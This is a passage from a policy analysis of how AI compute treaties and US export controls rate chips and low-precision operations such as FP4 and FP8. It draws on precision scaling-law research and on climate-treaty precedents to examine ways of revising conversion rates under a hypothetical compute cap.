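The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, has a closely related draft treaty. It rounds the H100 up to 990 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 15,840, so the limit for 16 chips is 253,440. The reference has to be exact, because even this small difference can change whether chips are within the limit. Sixteen H100s rated by their FP8 speed have a TPP of 253,312, which is just under the website's limit and just over the one in Scher and colleagues' draft. An owner could reply that the definition also equates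 one unit with one actual H100, so 16 chips are exactly 16 units. The Kyoto parties avoided this kind of dispute by naming the table and column each value came from.

Scher and colleagues add a memory limit that the website's version lacks. Any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also be in a monitored facility. The limit is meant to stop anyone from training a prohibited model across many small clusters, each below the compute limit. It also changes the exchange rate between chips. NVIDIA's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory compared with 80. On TPP alone, one H200 is worth one H100, but the memory limit allows an owner to keep only nine H200s unmonitored.

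Both drafts use a different exchange rate for training runs. They count FLOP as either the equivalent number of FP16 operations or the raw number in the format used, "whichever is higher". If an FP8 operation is worth half an FP16 operation, a run of 10²⁴ FP8 operations is equivalent to 5 × 10²³ FP16 operations, but it counts as 10²⁴ because the raw number is higher. Each low-precision operation in training therefore counts as one full operation. A 32-bit operation might count as two, since its FP16 equivalent could exceed one, but neither draft gives a conversion table.

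The rule is deliberately cautious, because a developer can never lower the total by switching to a shorter format. But it doesn't specify whether to compare the raw and converted figures for the whole run or for each operation. Suppose a developer performs 4 × 10²³ operations in FP32 and 3 × 10²³ in FP8, and inspectors convert by bit length. If they compare totals for the whole run, the FP16-equivalent is 9.5 × 10²³, the raw count is 7 × 10²³, and the developer may proceed with approval. If they use the higher figure for each operation, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁴ and the run is illegal.

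Under the hardware limit, the same low-precision work counts at a discount. For example, three chips could each be rated at one H100-equivalent even if the first supports only FP16, the second doubles its speed in FP8, and the third doubles it again in FP4. All three use the same share of the hardware limit, but the third can perform the raw operations that count towards the training limit four times as fast as the first.

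The mismatch weakens the hardware limit as a safeguard against secret training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. In FP16, the chips would have to run at peak speed the whole time, which they don't do in practice. In FP8, they would need to average only half their peak FP8 speed. If negotiators wanted unmonitored owners to have the same training capacity whatever chips they bought, they would have to count hardware by its fastest raw speed.

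### Who may change the drafts' numbers

Scher and colleagues give two bodies the power to make revisions. The Coalition Technical Body, a staff of experts under a Director-General, can propose changes to technical definitions. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's actions.

The Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds for training, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. A change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

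The emergency list includes the limits but omits the definitions of FLOP and H100-equivalent. If experts discovered that FP4 training was far more productive than assumed, the Director-General could lower the limit from 10²⁴ the same day, but giving FP4 operations more weight would require the ordinary procedure. Lowering the limit is an imprecise substitute, because it also tightens the rules for developers who still train in FP16. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can revise the rate more easily than the limit.

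The articles on definitions, amendment and training have no counterpart to Kyoto's protection for existing commitments. The threshold could fall to 5 × 10²³ FLOP when a developer is halfway through an approved run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the text does not specify whether the run may continue. The drafters may want this, since they aim to prevent a catastrophe and a guarantee that lasts until the end of a run would protect the work they fear. But governments that have consolidated their chips and planned their research around a threshold will want to know how much notice they would get of a change.

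### National quantities in TPP

Besides rating single chips, the United States has set TPP limits for whole countries. Neither example is a treaty, because the exporting country imposed both on its customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025 to regulate the worldwide spread of advanced models and large clusters of AI chips. Most countries outside a group of close allies and a group under arms embargoes each received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. At 15,824 TPP per H100, that is about 49,900 H100s. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per company per year (about 1,700 H100s), did not count against the allocation.

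The allocation is the closest thing in chip policy to a Kyoto assigned amount. It set a fixed number of units over several years, and buyers could fill it with any mixture of chips, converted at a rate in the regulations. It hardly operated, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. The export regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026 still include an instruction for applicants to calculate TPP separately for each country with an allocation, by adding up the TPP of every chip.

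The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of some exports to China and Macau that officials had previously expected to refuse. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads and writes data, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion FP16 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900, just under the limit.

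For each product, the exporter must show that the total TPP it sends to China and Macau is no more than half the total it has shipped to US customers since the product's launch. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' TPP and other specifications. The limit rises with US sales, so it works like a relative target with a moving baseline.

For a single product, the exchange rate cancels out. If NVIDIA has shipped 1 million H200s in the United States, it may send 500,000 to China, whatever the chip's TPP. The rule's introduction states the limit as a share of "product" instead of TPP. The two wordings could give different limits if an application covered several chips and officials pooled their TPP. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 chips rated 20,000 and 100,000 rated 5,000 at home. Half of its combined TPP is 1.25 billion, so it could export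 62,500 of the stronger chips if it exported none of the weaker ones. A limit for each product would allow only 50,000 of the stronger chips. The phrase "same advanced computing commodities" suggests that officials should treat each product separately, though it does not quite rule out pooling.

A value revision would affect these provisions very differently. Suppose the Bureau decided that an FP8 operation was worth 0.7 of an FP16 operation instead of 0.5. The H100 and H200 would each be rated at 1,979 × 0.7 × 16, or about 22,200. A country's old allocation of 790 million would then cover only about 35,600 chips, 29 percent fewer than before. The 50 percent limit on H200 sales would still allow the same number, but the H200 would no longer qualify for sale because its rating would exceed 21,000.

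### The metrics that export officials replaced

Export officials weighted computer operations long before AI chips existed. For more than a decade, the United States and its partners rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 2006 they replaced it with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reprints both formulas in full and explains why they changed.

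CTP covered operations of every length and multiplied their speed by a weight, L:

L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

Word length is the number of bits. A 64-bit operation had a weight of 1, a 32-bit operation 0.67 and a 16-bit operation 0.5. The next table compares these weights with those under the other rules in this section, with a 64-bit operation set to 1. The row for the draft agreements assumes that "equivalent" means proportional to bit length.

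| Rule | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CTP | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| APP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPP | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Draft agreements, training | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

CTP's weights fell more slowly than the number of bits, which favoured processors that could perform many short operations at once. By the 2000s, ordinary processors had circuits for sound and video that did this. A processor that could perform four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation scored 4 × 0.5, or twice its 64-bit rating, and the formula used the highest result. The Bureau found that CTP overstated the scientific capability of such machines by up to a factor of two. This made cheap computers look too powerful compared with the specialised supercomputers that mattered for weapons research.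 Under TPP's proportional weights, the same processor would have scored 4 × 0.25, which equals its 64-bit rating.

CTP also discounted each extra processor. In a machine whose processors had separate memories and fast connections, the second through 32nd processors counted at 75 percent of their speed, and this percentage fell in steps to 30 percent for processors beyond the 256th. A machine with 512 identical processors was therefore rated as if it had about 207. TPP has no such discount, so a cluster of 512 chips has 512 times the rating of one chip. This is simpler but doesn't account for the performance lost when many chips work together.

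APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Officials multiply each processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it is not, then add the results to get a total in "weighted teraflops" (trillions of weighted operations per second). A vector processor is built to perform one instruction on a long row of numbers. The factor of 0.3 roughly approximated how supercomputers with the two kinds of processor compared over a range of applications.

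The change from CTP to APP was a metric replacement. CTP measured general computing ability, while APP measured performance on the scientific calculations that national security agencies cared about. Two machines with equal CTP could have very different APP, so there was no fixed ratio for converting old ratings to new ones. Officials had to find new limits for every rule that used CTP.

Officials set the new limits in two ways. For the main limit on exports of computers, they ignored the old number and made a fresh judgment. The Defense and Energy departments studied their own machines and ran benchmark tests, and officials considered what other countries could already build, including Chinese clusters made from widely available parts. They settled on 0.75 weighted teraflops. For lesser limits in US law with no international counterpart, officials looked for a chip whose CTP matched the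 old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. The lowest limit, 6 million theoretical operations per second, was close to the rating of an Intel 386 processor from the 1980s, so it became 0.00001 weighted teraflops.

A reference chip makes conversion easy, but the resulting limit depends on which chip the official picks. A vector processor and an ordinary one with the same CTP and the same 64-bit speed would have given limits that differed by a factor of three.

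The change was fast by the standards of the climate treaties. The United States proposed the limit in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls on military and dual-use goods. The group agreed in December, and the American rule took effect on 24 April 2006. Under a 1998 defence law, the President had to send Congress a report 60 days before changing the limit for certain countries. The search for an alternative had taken much longer. Proposals since 1999 had ranged from counting processors to formulas that included memory and connection speeds. Officials rejected these because the definitions were difficult or because manufacturers would have had to reveal more confidential data.

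Officials replaced CTP for computers but kept it for chips and chip-making technology, including for a limit of 40,000 million theoretical operations per second in one licence exception. Exporters therefore had to use both metrics. The Bureau also found an old limit of 500 million in a section on licence procedures, which earlier officials had repeatedly forgotten to update when the main limit rose. When many separate rules use the same unit, regulators need a complete list of those rules, or a revision will miss some.

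After the replacement, officials kept the new formula and went back to adjusting the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records one increase in the limit for high-performance computers, agreed in 2015 and reported to Congress in June 2016.

APP addressed officials' concern in 2006 that short operations were inflating the ratings of harmless machines. Under its rules, a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has a speed of zero. An AI chip built only for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic would therefore have no rating, however large a model it could train. When the United States decided in 2022 to restrict such chips, it needed a metric that counted short operations again.

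## How far conversion rates between number formats and chips can be measured

A GWP depends on measurable physical properties, such as how strongly a gas absorbs infrared radiation and how long it stays in the air. For computation, engineers can time a chip in each number format, and researchers can train models in different formats and compare the results. Timing a chip is straightforward, but measuring how much an operation contributes to a finished model is much harder, and estimates have changed considerably since 2024.

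### Why shorter formats run faster

Halving the bits in a number format roughly doubles a chip's operations per second, because shorter numbers need simpler circuits and less data movement, but chip designers choose the exact ratio. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists speeds relative to BF16, a 16-bit format, for two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. Both run 8-bit formats twice as fast as BF16, but run 6-bit formats no faster than 8-bit ones. The GB200 runs 4-bit formats four times as fast as BF16, and the GB300 runs them six times as fast.

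The GB300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Because an FP4 operation counts half as much as an FP8 operation toward TPP, the chip's rating is 50 percent higher than it would be without FP4.

Developers rarely get a chip's full nominal speedup from switching number formats. In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) timed their own FP4 training software on an NVIDIA RTX 5090, which is nominally twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Training was up to about 1.8 times as fast as in FP8.

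### What four bits leave out

A number in the usual 4-bit format can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover a useful range, the chip stores a shared multiplier for each block of numbers. In the MXFP4 format, 32 numbers share an 8-bit multiplier, which must be a power of two. In NVIDIA's NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit multiplier, which can also fall between powers of two. With the multipliers included, MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 about 4.5, although TPP would treat both as 4.

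Rounding causes the most trouble in the gradients, the values used to adjust each parameter during training. If small gradients always round down to zero, the model never learns from them. Developers therefore use stochastic rounding, which removes this bias but adds noise by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average.

An FP4 operation could be worth less than a quarter of an FP16 operation if rounding errors spoil the training. It could also be worth much more than a quarter, because training may not need most of the detail in a 16-bit number. If a developer could switch a whole run to FP4 and get an equally good model from the same number of operations, the two kinds of operation would be worth the same. Only training experiments can show what an FP4 operation is worth, because bit length measures only the hardware resources it uses.

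### Scaling laws as a source of weights

The most promising way to measure that worth is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A common form is:

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other symbols on the right are fitted constants.

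Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added precision to this formula. They trained 465 language models in formats of 3 to 16 bits, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and checked their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. A model trained at low precision did about as well as a smaller model trained at high precision. When the whole model uses b bits, its effective size is approximately:

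N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−b/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to low precision. The term is cubed because rounding affects three parts of the model: its parameters, the intermediate results it calculates, and the stored results it reuses while processing text.

This formula implies an exchange rate. A run takes about 6 × N × D operations. If low precision makes the model perform like one with N_eff parameters, the developer could have reached the same loss with 6 × N_eff × D high-precision operations. Each low-precision operation is therefore worth N_eff ÷ N of a high-precision one.

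Kumar and colleagues assumed that the compute an operation uses is proportional to its bit length, which is also how TPP weights operations. On that assumption, they found that 7 to 8 bits give the best model for a given amount of compute, and that below 4 bits a model would have to be more than four times as large to compensate. Both results fit a γ of about 4. At that value, an 8-bit operation is worth 0.68 of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation 0.27, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 under TPP.

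These weights are only indicative. The experiments used integers, which lose more than floating-point numbers of the same length, and rounded values only in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. Kumar and colleagues emphasize the form of their law more than its fitted constants, because small differences in implementation can change the constants drastically.

Later research has kept the idea of an effective model size but changed the numbers. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports significant deviations from the earlier law at low precision. Its own formula accounts for how a format divides its bits between range and detail, and how many numbers share a multiplier. *QuEST* (2025) used a different training method, which lowered the best precision from 7 or 8 bits to around 4. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still treats lower precision as a loss of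 effective parameters but uses a different curve.

Nobody has derived such a curve from first principles for a real language model. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) begins that work on a much simpler statistical model and describes current understanding as "predominantly empirical". An estimate of methane's GWP may be off by 40 percent, but scientists know which physical quantities to measure more accurately. No comparable theory exists for how much an FP4 operation is worth.

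### An illustrative weight for FP4

Castro and colleagues fitted a law that treats the two passes of each training step separately. In the forward pass, which takes about a third of the operations, the model makes its predictions. In the backward pass, the software calculates gradients from the errors. According to the law, low precision in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, and low precision in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of data.

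The researchers trained models with 30 to 200 million parameters, plus one with about 7 billion to check that training stayed stable. In the 30-million-parameter models, their MXFP4 method, Quartet, kept 64 percent of the effective parameters and 94 percent of the effective data compared with FP8. An FP4 run therefore reaches the same loss as an FP8 run that has 0.64 times as many parameters and 0.94 times as many tokens. That smaller FP8 run takes 0.64 × 0.94, or 0.60, times as many operations as the FP4 run, so an FP4 operation is worth about 0.6 of an FP8 one.

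Castro and colleagues treat FP8 as losing nothing compared with 16-bit formats. If that is right, an FP4 operation is also worth 0.6 of an FP16 operation, more than twice the 0.25 it is assigned under TPP. At a rate of 0.6, developers gain by using FP4 instead of FP8, but the size of the gain depends on the chip. If FP4 runs twice as fast as FP8, they get 20 percent more useful training per hour. The gain is only 8 percent with the measured 1.8-fold speedup, but 80 percent on a chip that runs FP4 three times as fast.

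The weight depends heavily on software. Castro and colleagues also tested older methods of 4-bit training. The best of them, LUQ with 4-bit integers, kept half of the effective parameters and 15 percent of the effective data, which gives a weight of 0.075. The same method with FP4 numbers has a weight below 0.001, and two other methods were unstable. A regulator who had fixed the rate at LUQ's 0.075 would have counted FP4 operations at an eighth of their weight under Quartet.

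These results are also hard to use in a cap, because a cap adds operations up. If a developer uses FP4 only in the forward pass and FP8 in the backward pass, the run is worth 0.64 of an FP8 run by the Quartet figures. Two-thirds of its operations are still in FP8, and if those count in full, they contribute 0.67, so the FP4 operations would need a weight slightly below zero to give the right total. If only the backward pass uses FP4, the run is worth 0.94, and each FP4 operation would need a weight of 0.91. No single weight for FP4 is right in both cases, because errors in one part of the training reduce the value of the rest. Adding up is a much better approximation for greenhouse gases.

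### Evidence from larger models

The largest experiment in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which NVIDIA called the longest publicly documented 4-bit run at the time. The model's loss stayed within 1 percent of an FP8 model's for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5 percent higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics and about three points worse at coding.

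A regulator who compared models by their MMLU-Pro scores would therefore conclude that an FP4 operation is worth almost as much as an FP8 one. Comparing them by loss gives a lower figure. NVIDIA researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5 percent higher with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, so an MXFP4 operation was worth about 0.74 of an NVFP4 operation, although both formats have 4 bits.

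This also allows a rough check on the weight of 0.6. If closing one percentage point of a loss gap takes 36 percent more tokens, closing NVFP4's 1.5-point gap would take about 59 percent more. An NVFP4 operation would then be worth 0.63 BF16 operations, and an MXFP4 operation 0.46. The true values are probably lower, because each further reduction in loss tends to need more data than the last.

Even these runs were only partly in FP4. Training failed when NVIDIA's researchers used FP4 in every linear layer (the layers that do most of the multiplication), so they kept about 15 percent of those layers in BF16. They also found that switching to BF16 near the end of a run reduces the loss gap. An FP4 operation therefore seems to do less harm early in a run than in the final stage.

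The newest results are from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), in which Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined techniques from NVIDIA's method and the successor to Quartet. They used 1 trillion tokens each to train the 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model with about 3 billion parameters active at a time. The final losses were less than 1.2 and 0.81 percent above those from BF16 training. For the smaller model, the rough calculation above now gives a weight of about 0.69.

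Agrusa and colleagues also show why short tests are a poor basis for an exchange rate. Training of the 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in FP4 broke down after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025) had reported FP4 results close to BF16 for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but after only 100 billion tokens. To get a reliable rate, a testing body would have to pay for long runs on large models and repeat them whenever developers found a better method.

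### What one chip is worth in another

Chip speeds are easier to compare. The next table gives dense speeds (without sparsity) in trillions of operations per second, and memory bandwidth in terabytes per second. Most of the figures come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), in which the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warns against large exports of these chips.

| Chip | FP16 | 8-bit | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
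|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 3.4 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 4.8 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 750 | 1,500 | None | 3.2 |

(The B300 figures are an eighth of those for an eight-chip server. The 910C figures follow from the Institute's comparison with the H200, and its FP16 speed assumes half the 8-bit speed.)

In December 2025, when the Institute published its report, the B300 was NVIDIA's flagship and the 910C was China's best chip. NVIDIA planned to release a new generation, Rubin, in late 2026, and Huawei had also announced successors.

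Even speeds reported as dense need checking. Castro and colleagues list a dense FP4 speed of 18,000 trillion operations per second for the B200, the chip before the B300. The Institute's server figures imply 9,000, so the higher number probably includes sparsity.

The next table shows how many of the second chip the first is worth under different measures.

| Chips compared | 8-bit speed | Speed in each chip's fastest format | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
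|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and H100 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| B300 and 910C | 3.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| H200 and 910C | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The number format matters most when only one of the chips supports FP4. Neither the H200 nor the 910C supports formats below 8 bits, so three of the four measures agree on the conversion rate between these chips. The B300 supports FP4 and the H100 does not, so one B300 is worth between 2.3 and 6.8 H100s, depending on the measure. If an FP4 operation is worth 0.6 of an FP8 operation, one B300 does as much useful training as 4.1 H100s, compared with 3.4 under TPP.

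Training usually depends on arithmetic speed. Inference, the use of a finished model, depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory to produce each piece of text but does little arithmetic with them. The H200 and H100 have the same arithmetic speed, yet NVIDIA reports up to twice the inference performance for the H200 because of its larger and faster memory. The H20, a version NVIDIA slowed down to comply with export rules, has 15 percent of the H100's FP8 speed but is still good value for some inference.

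The measured speed ratio between two chips also depends on the network linking the chips in each system. NVIDIA advertised that its GB200 was 30 times as fast as the H200 at inference. The Institute for Progress traced a factor of 2 to the use of FP4 on the GB200 alone, and a factor of 3.5 to a large model that needed more tightly linked chips than the H200 system offered. Without these two factors, the ratio is 4.3. NVIDIA's own test of an H200 against a B200 in FP8, without the larger network, gave the same ratio.

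All these ratios assume that the software works equally well on both chips. The Institute describes Huawei's software as prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters, so the 910C may be worth less in practice than its specifications suggest. A treaty could adjust the ratios for bad software, but it would have to remove the adjustment when Huawei fixed the problem.

### A lead of 21 or 49 times

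The same uncertainty affects comparisons between countries. The Institute estimated that the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips produced in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled to China. The figure depends on whether the calculation uses FP8 or FP4 speeds for Blackwell chips.

The lower figure is for FP8 and the higher one for FP4. The Institute assumed that 70 percent of American computing power could benefit from 4-bit formats and that a B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Tripling 70 percent of the American total and leaving the rest unchanged multiplies the total by 2.4. China's total stays the same because the Institute assumed that Huawei's chips could not use FP4. The lead therefore grows from 21 to about 50, close to the published 49.

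The Institute had earlier used TPP to estimate the lead at 31. That is between the other two figures because TPP counts an FP4 operation as half an FP8 one. With the illustrative weight of 0.6, the lead would be about 33. The forecast of how many chips each country would make is the same in every case, so two governments could agree on it and still disagree by more than a factor of two about their relative strength.

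### How much the rates have moved

Methane's 100-year GWP rose by a third between 1996 and 2013 and then stayed almost the same. Estimates of how much a 4-bit operation is worth relative to an 8-bit one have changed faster. The law that Kumar and colleagues published in November 2024 implies a value of about 0.4. Quartet reached 0.6 six months later, an increase of half. Part of the difference comes from comparing integers with floating-point numbers, but better training methods also contributed. The precision that gives the best model for the resources it uses fell from 7 or 8 bits to about 4 between November 2024 and February 2025.

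Hardware ratios change with each generation of chips. NVIDIA's FP4 speed went from twice the FP8 speed on the B200 to three times on the B300. In the roughly three years between the H100's release in 2022 and the first Blackwell deliveries to customers, NVIDIA's flagship became 2.3 times as fast in FP8, but 6.8 times as fast if each chip runs its fastest format.

Developers take longer to adopt a new format than chipmakers take to offer it. The Institute cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that found earlier formats took three to four years to spread widely. In 2025 most notable models still used 16-bit training, and as of that December no flagship model was known to have used FP4. A rate for FP4 might therefore have little effect for several years and then suddenly matter a great deal.

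When that happens, it will also change the useful training capacity of existing chips. An owner of 1,000 B300s who trains in FP8 has the useful training capacity of about 2,300 H100s. If the owner learns to train equally large models in FP4 at a weight of 0.6, the same chips have the capacity of about 4,100 H100s.

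## Ways to revise a conversion rate, worked through on one compute cap

If new experiments show that FP4 operations are worth more than a treaty's conversion rate implies, the treaty's ratings for chips already in use are too low. The example below compares several ways negotiators can respond. Its treaty, parties and chips are all invented.

In this example, two parties are each capped at 400,000 units of computing capacity, where one unit is one PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations per second) in FP16, or the equivalent. A chip's rating is its FP16 speed or its FP4 speed multiplied by a weight, whichever is higher. Party A has 100,000 chips that run at 2.5 PFLOP/s in FP16 and 15 in FP4. Party B has 500,000 older chips that run at 0.8 PFLOP/s in FP16 and do not support FP4. These speeds are close to those of NVIDIA's B300 and Huawei's 910C, but the example leaves out 8-bit formats.

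The treaty starts with an FP4 weight of 0.25, in proportion to the number of bits. Each of A's chips has a rating of 3.75, so A holds 375,000 units and B holds 400,000. New experiments put the weight at 0.35. This raises the rating of each of A's chips to 5.25 and A's total to 525,000, well over the limit, although A has bought no new chips. B's total doesn't depend on the weight.

A rule for handling the new weight can protect effort (how much hardware each party must give up or may add), equality (the same limit for both parties) or accuracy (ratings that match the best evidence).

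### Keeping the old weight until the next period

Under a freeze, the weight stays at 0.25 until a new set of limits begins. A complies and can add about 6,700 chips. The limit of 400,000 and the hardware each party may hold also stay the same. The count is less accurate, because A's permitted 106,700 chips amount to 560,000 units at the new weight.

A gains, at least at first. Before the switch, it would probably fill its remaining allowance with FP4 chips, since the treaty undervalues them. B has an even stronger reason to buy them. If B replaced its whole stock with A's type of chip, it could also hold 106,700. Each party would then have 560,000 units of real capacity under a limit meant to allow 400,000. If B can't buy such chips, perhaps because of export controls, A keeps its advantage until the period ends.

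This rule has a full precedent in Article 5.3 of the Kyoto Protocol, which kept new global warming potential values out of existing commitments. When the parties negotiated limits for the next period, A would know that a limit of 400,000 under the new weight would allow it only 76,200 chips. If it had bought up to its old allowance, it would have to retire about 30,500 chips, compared with 23,800 if the weight had changed at once. A would therefore have a strong reason to demand a higher limit, and its extra chips would strengthen its bargaining position.

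Announcing the next weight early would discourage this buying. The treaty could also require both parties to report their holdings at the 0.35 weight, for information only, while still complying at 0.25. B could then see how far A's real capacity exceeded the limit.

Other rules might change before the treaty does. If an export-control authority adopted 0.35 while the treaty stayed at 0.25, the same chip would have two official ratings. The Durban decision that repeated Kyoto's protection also encouraged governments to use the same metric and values across climate agreements, according to the UNFCCC report.

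### Changing the weight on a common date

The parties could instead apply 0.35 from a date announced in advance and leave the limit at 400,000. This keeps the limits equal and the ratings accurate, but A must retire about 23,800 chips, nearly a quarter of its stock, while B retires none. At the illustrative weight of 0.6 derived from the Quartet experiments, A would have to retire about 55,600.

A could also comply by permanently disabling FP4 on some chips, which would lower their rating to 2.5. Disabling it on about 45,500 chips would bring A's total down to 400,000. A would keep its full FP16 capacity of 250,000 PFLOP/s, compared with 190,500 if it retired chips, but would lose more of its FP4 capacity. Inspectors would need to confirm that nobody could switch FP4 back on. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, and only two of them restrict chip speed or number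 format.

The notice period has to be long enough for A to comply. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, surplus and broken chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, and owners may not destroy chips without supervision. If A had six months, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of about 130 chips a day. Selling chips abroad instead would also take time, because the draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer.

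Destroying surplus chips is a poor response to an uncertain weight. If later experiments lowered the weight to 0.26, A's original stock would be back under the limit, but the chips would be gone. Global warming potentials have reversed in this way, as HFC-23's did twice. The treaty could instead let A keep its surplus chips switched off under seal for a few years. This would require continuous monitoring, since A could reconnect the chips much faster than it could replace them.

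During the notice period, A would stop buying FP4 chips and bring forward its largest training runs. It would also dispute the evidence for 0.35, while B pressed for an early date. Either party to a two-party treaty can block a decision that needs consensus, so the two would have to agree beforehand to accept a testing body's findings, perhaps within a fixed range. They would then argue over the body's membership.

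The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is a model for such a change, and its parties have used it to revise a conversion value. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowers the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. Ozone-depleting potential is the damage a substance does to the ozone layer relative to the same mass of CFC-11, a refrigerant. The parties adopted the change on 7 December 1995 with several others, most of which took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

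The change to methyl bromide was much easier to accept than A's loss of chips would be. Methyl bromide is the only substance in its annex, and the protocol limits it to a percentage of each country's own past level. Lowering its value reduced the baseline and current use by the same factor, so no country had to cut more than before. Under the UNFCCC, decision 7/CP.27 also set a common date for all countries to use new values, but only in reports. Neither case shows that a government would accept a revision that put it far over a limit.

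The voting rule can depend on the weights. UNEP reproduces two versions of the Montreal Protocol's rule. The older one required the majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of controlled substances, while the current one counts countries. If a compute treaty counted votes by capacity, the new weight would move the majority from B, which holds 52 percent of the units at the old weight, to A, which holds 57 percent at the new one.

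### Recalculating each party's limit

A third approach adopts 0.35 but scales each party's limit by the change in the rating of its own holdings. A's rating rises by 40 percent, so its limit rises from 400,000 to 560,000, while B's stays at 400,000. A still has room for about 6,700 more chips, as it did before the revision. This approach uses the more accurate rate and keeps the effort required of each party the same, but the parties no longer have equal limits.

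A gains more from this recalculation than from a freeze. With 560,000 units it could hold 700,000 of B's older chips, compared with 500,000 under the old weight. B loses the chance to catch up by buying modern chips, because its 400,000 units now allow only 76,200 of A's type. The recalculation permanently gives the parties unequal limits because their holdings happened to differ on one day.

The choice of that day therefore matters. If B knew that a recalculation was coming, it could replace 100,000 of its chips with about 21,300 of A's type. Its total at the old weight would still be 400,000, but its recalculated limit would be 432,000. A cannot gain this way because all its chips already support FP4. To remove the incentive, the treaty could calculate the new limits from holdings on a date before anybody published the new evidence.

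The Kigali Amendment took the opposite approach for developing countries. UNEP's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* bases their HFC limits partly on average use in 2020–2022 or, for some countries, 2024–2026. Because the parties agreed this in 2016, before those years began, a country could get a higher limit by using more HFCs during them. The later years allowed for countries whose use was still growing. In a compute treaty, the same rule would reward a party for buying chips quickly.

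California recalculated an emissions limit when it replaced the SAR values with the AR4 values. The California Air Resources Board's page *California GHG Emissions Limits* explains that state law required emissions to return to their 1990 level by 2020. The board approved a 1990 level of 427 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2007 and raised it to 431 million in 2014. It also uses the revised figure to calculate later targets, such as a 40 percent cut by 2030. The revision raised the limit by only 0.9 percent, and California didn't need a rival's agreement because it was adjusting its own limit.

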